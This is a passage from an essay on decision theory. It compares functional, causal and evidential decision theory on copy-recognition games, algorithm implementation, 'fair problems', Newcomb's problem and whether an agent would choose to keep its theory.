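The function rule has the agent cooperate with any exact copy of itself. Recognising a copy is difficult, especially if someone has disguised its code. No program could do this in every case, because a program that could tell whether any two programs always agree could also solve the halting problem. An agent that is unsure can still assign a probability to facing a copy. If the opponent's move would otherwise be independent of the agent's, this probability serves as *s*, and the agent cooperates when *s* is above one half.

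Cases where there is no fact to be right or wrong about would be harder to deal with. MacAskill argues in his critique that there is no real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of answers we would expect to be positive. It might calculate the negative of each sum, or it might add normally and come from a country where the sign means "positive", and its circuits would be the same in either case.

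*Computational Implementation* (2016) argues that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. On this view, a calculator that gave random answers would not be adding. But two models may accurately describe the same machine, as seems to be true of the foreign calculator. The choice between them makes little difference there, because on either description, the calculator would have displayed −7337 if the sum had been 7337. The choice would matter if a machine matched the agent's program only under a very strained translation, and FDT would then need a limit on which translations count.

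Under the consistency rule, what an agent should do depends on how much it has worked out. Before it compares the programs, all four outcomes are consistent with what it knows, and the rule gives it no answer. After it proves that the programs always agree, only the two matching outcomes remain, and it cooperates. If it then proves what its own program will return, only one outcome remains, and the agent has nothing to compare it with.

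If we compare whole programs, the results rule clearly favors cooperation, because programs that cooperate with a translated copy of themselves earn 2 and programs that defect earn 1. But an agent that learns from its own experiments could conclude the opposite. Suppose both copies normally defect but occasionally cooperate at random. If their random choices are independent, a copy that tries cooperating will usually meet a defector and earn 0, so it will learn to keep defecting. If both copies used the same pseudorandom generator with the same seed, they would try cooperating at the same time and each earn 2.

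### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares hope to compare theories without relying on intuitions about each case. They look at how much agents earn in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Some such restriction is needed because a problem could reward agents just for following a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells agents to take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If a reliable predictor rewarded its followers and punished everyone else, they would earn the most, but this would hardly show that the theory was correct. Yudkowsky and Soares also exclude problems that punish an agent for what she would do in a different problem, for example because she would take the $100 in the Cosmic Ray Problem.

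This standard doesn't yet handle the game against a stored copy of an FDT agent. Suppose a player presses a red or blue button and loses $100 if a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, presses the same color. Fiona always loses the money, while Carl, who follows CDT, may keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should instead compare Fiona's result with Carl's in a game against a copy of Carl. That comparison is reasonable here, but they don't know how to find the corresponding game in general, or whether one always exists.

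To compare decision theories fairly, we would have to decide what makes two problems the same. In Newcomb's problem, Carl, who follows CDT, usually faces an empty box, and Fiona, who follows FDT, usually faces a full one. If the predictor's rule defines the problem, they faced the same problem and Fiona did better. If the contents of the box define it, they faced different problems, and each would have earned $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Agents who follow FDT hold the rule fixed, while those who follow CDT hold the contents fixed, so people who disagree about the theories will also disagree about which comparison is fair.

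Schwarz finds a similar problem in the word "depends". If an outcome depends on an action whenever the action is evidence for it, then EDT often does better than FDT. If "depends" is read counterfactually, causal theorists call Newcomb's problem unfair. Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard by which FDT always does best.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of argument against CDT. A causal theorist says taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it is better whatever box B contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test. Fairness doesn't seem any more neutral, since what an agent "would do" is itself a counterfactual.

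As Demski and Garrabrant observe, comparing agents by putting them into the same problem also requires first dividing the world into an agent and everything else, and making that division is most of the work. With exact and partial copies, the theories disagree partly about how to make it.

A less partisan test is whether an agent who follows a theory would choose to keep following it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT fails this test, because a CDT agent who expected to face Newcomb's problem would change herself to stop following CDT in future cases. But she would keep following it in cases where the predictor had already made a forecast. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time in this way.

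Even if we count this against CDT, it doesn't show that agents must suppose mathematics is different. The CDT agent changes herself because later predictors would then examine a different program, which is an ordinary possibility. She has no comparable reason to become an agent that cooperates with the aliens' machine, since nothing she does to herself will affect it.

The strongest case for having to consider false mathematics is therefore narrow. In it, an agent is certain which function it runs and plays against an independently built machine that runs the same function. If the agent won't suppose that the function returns anything other than its actual output, it needs another reason to treat the two moves as linked. An EDT agent has one as long as it is still unsure what it will do, because its own move is evidence about the machine's, but a CDT agent has no such reason and defects.
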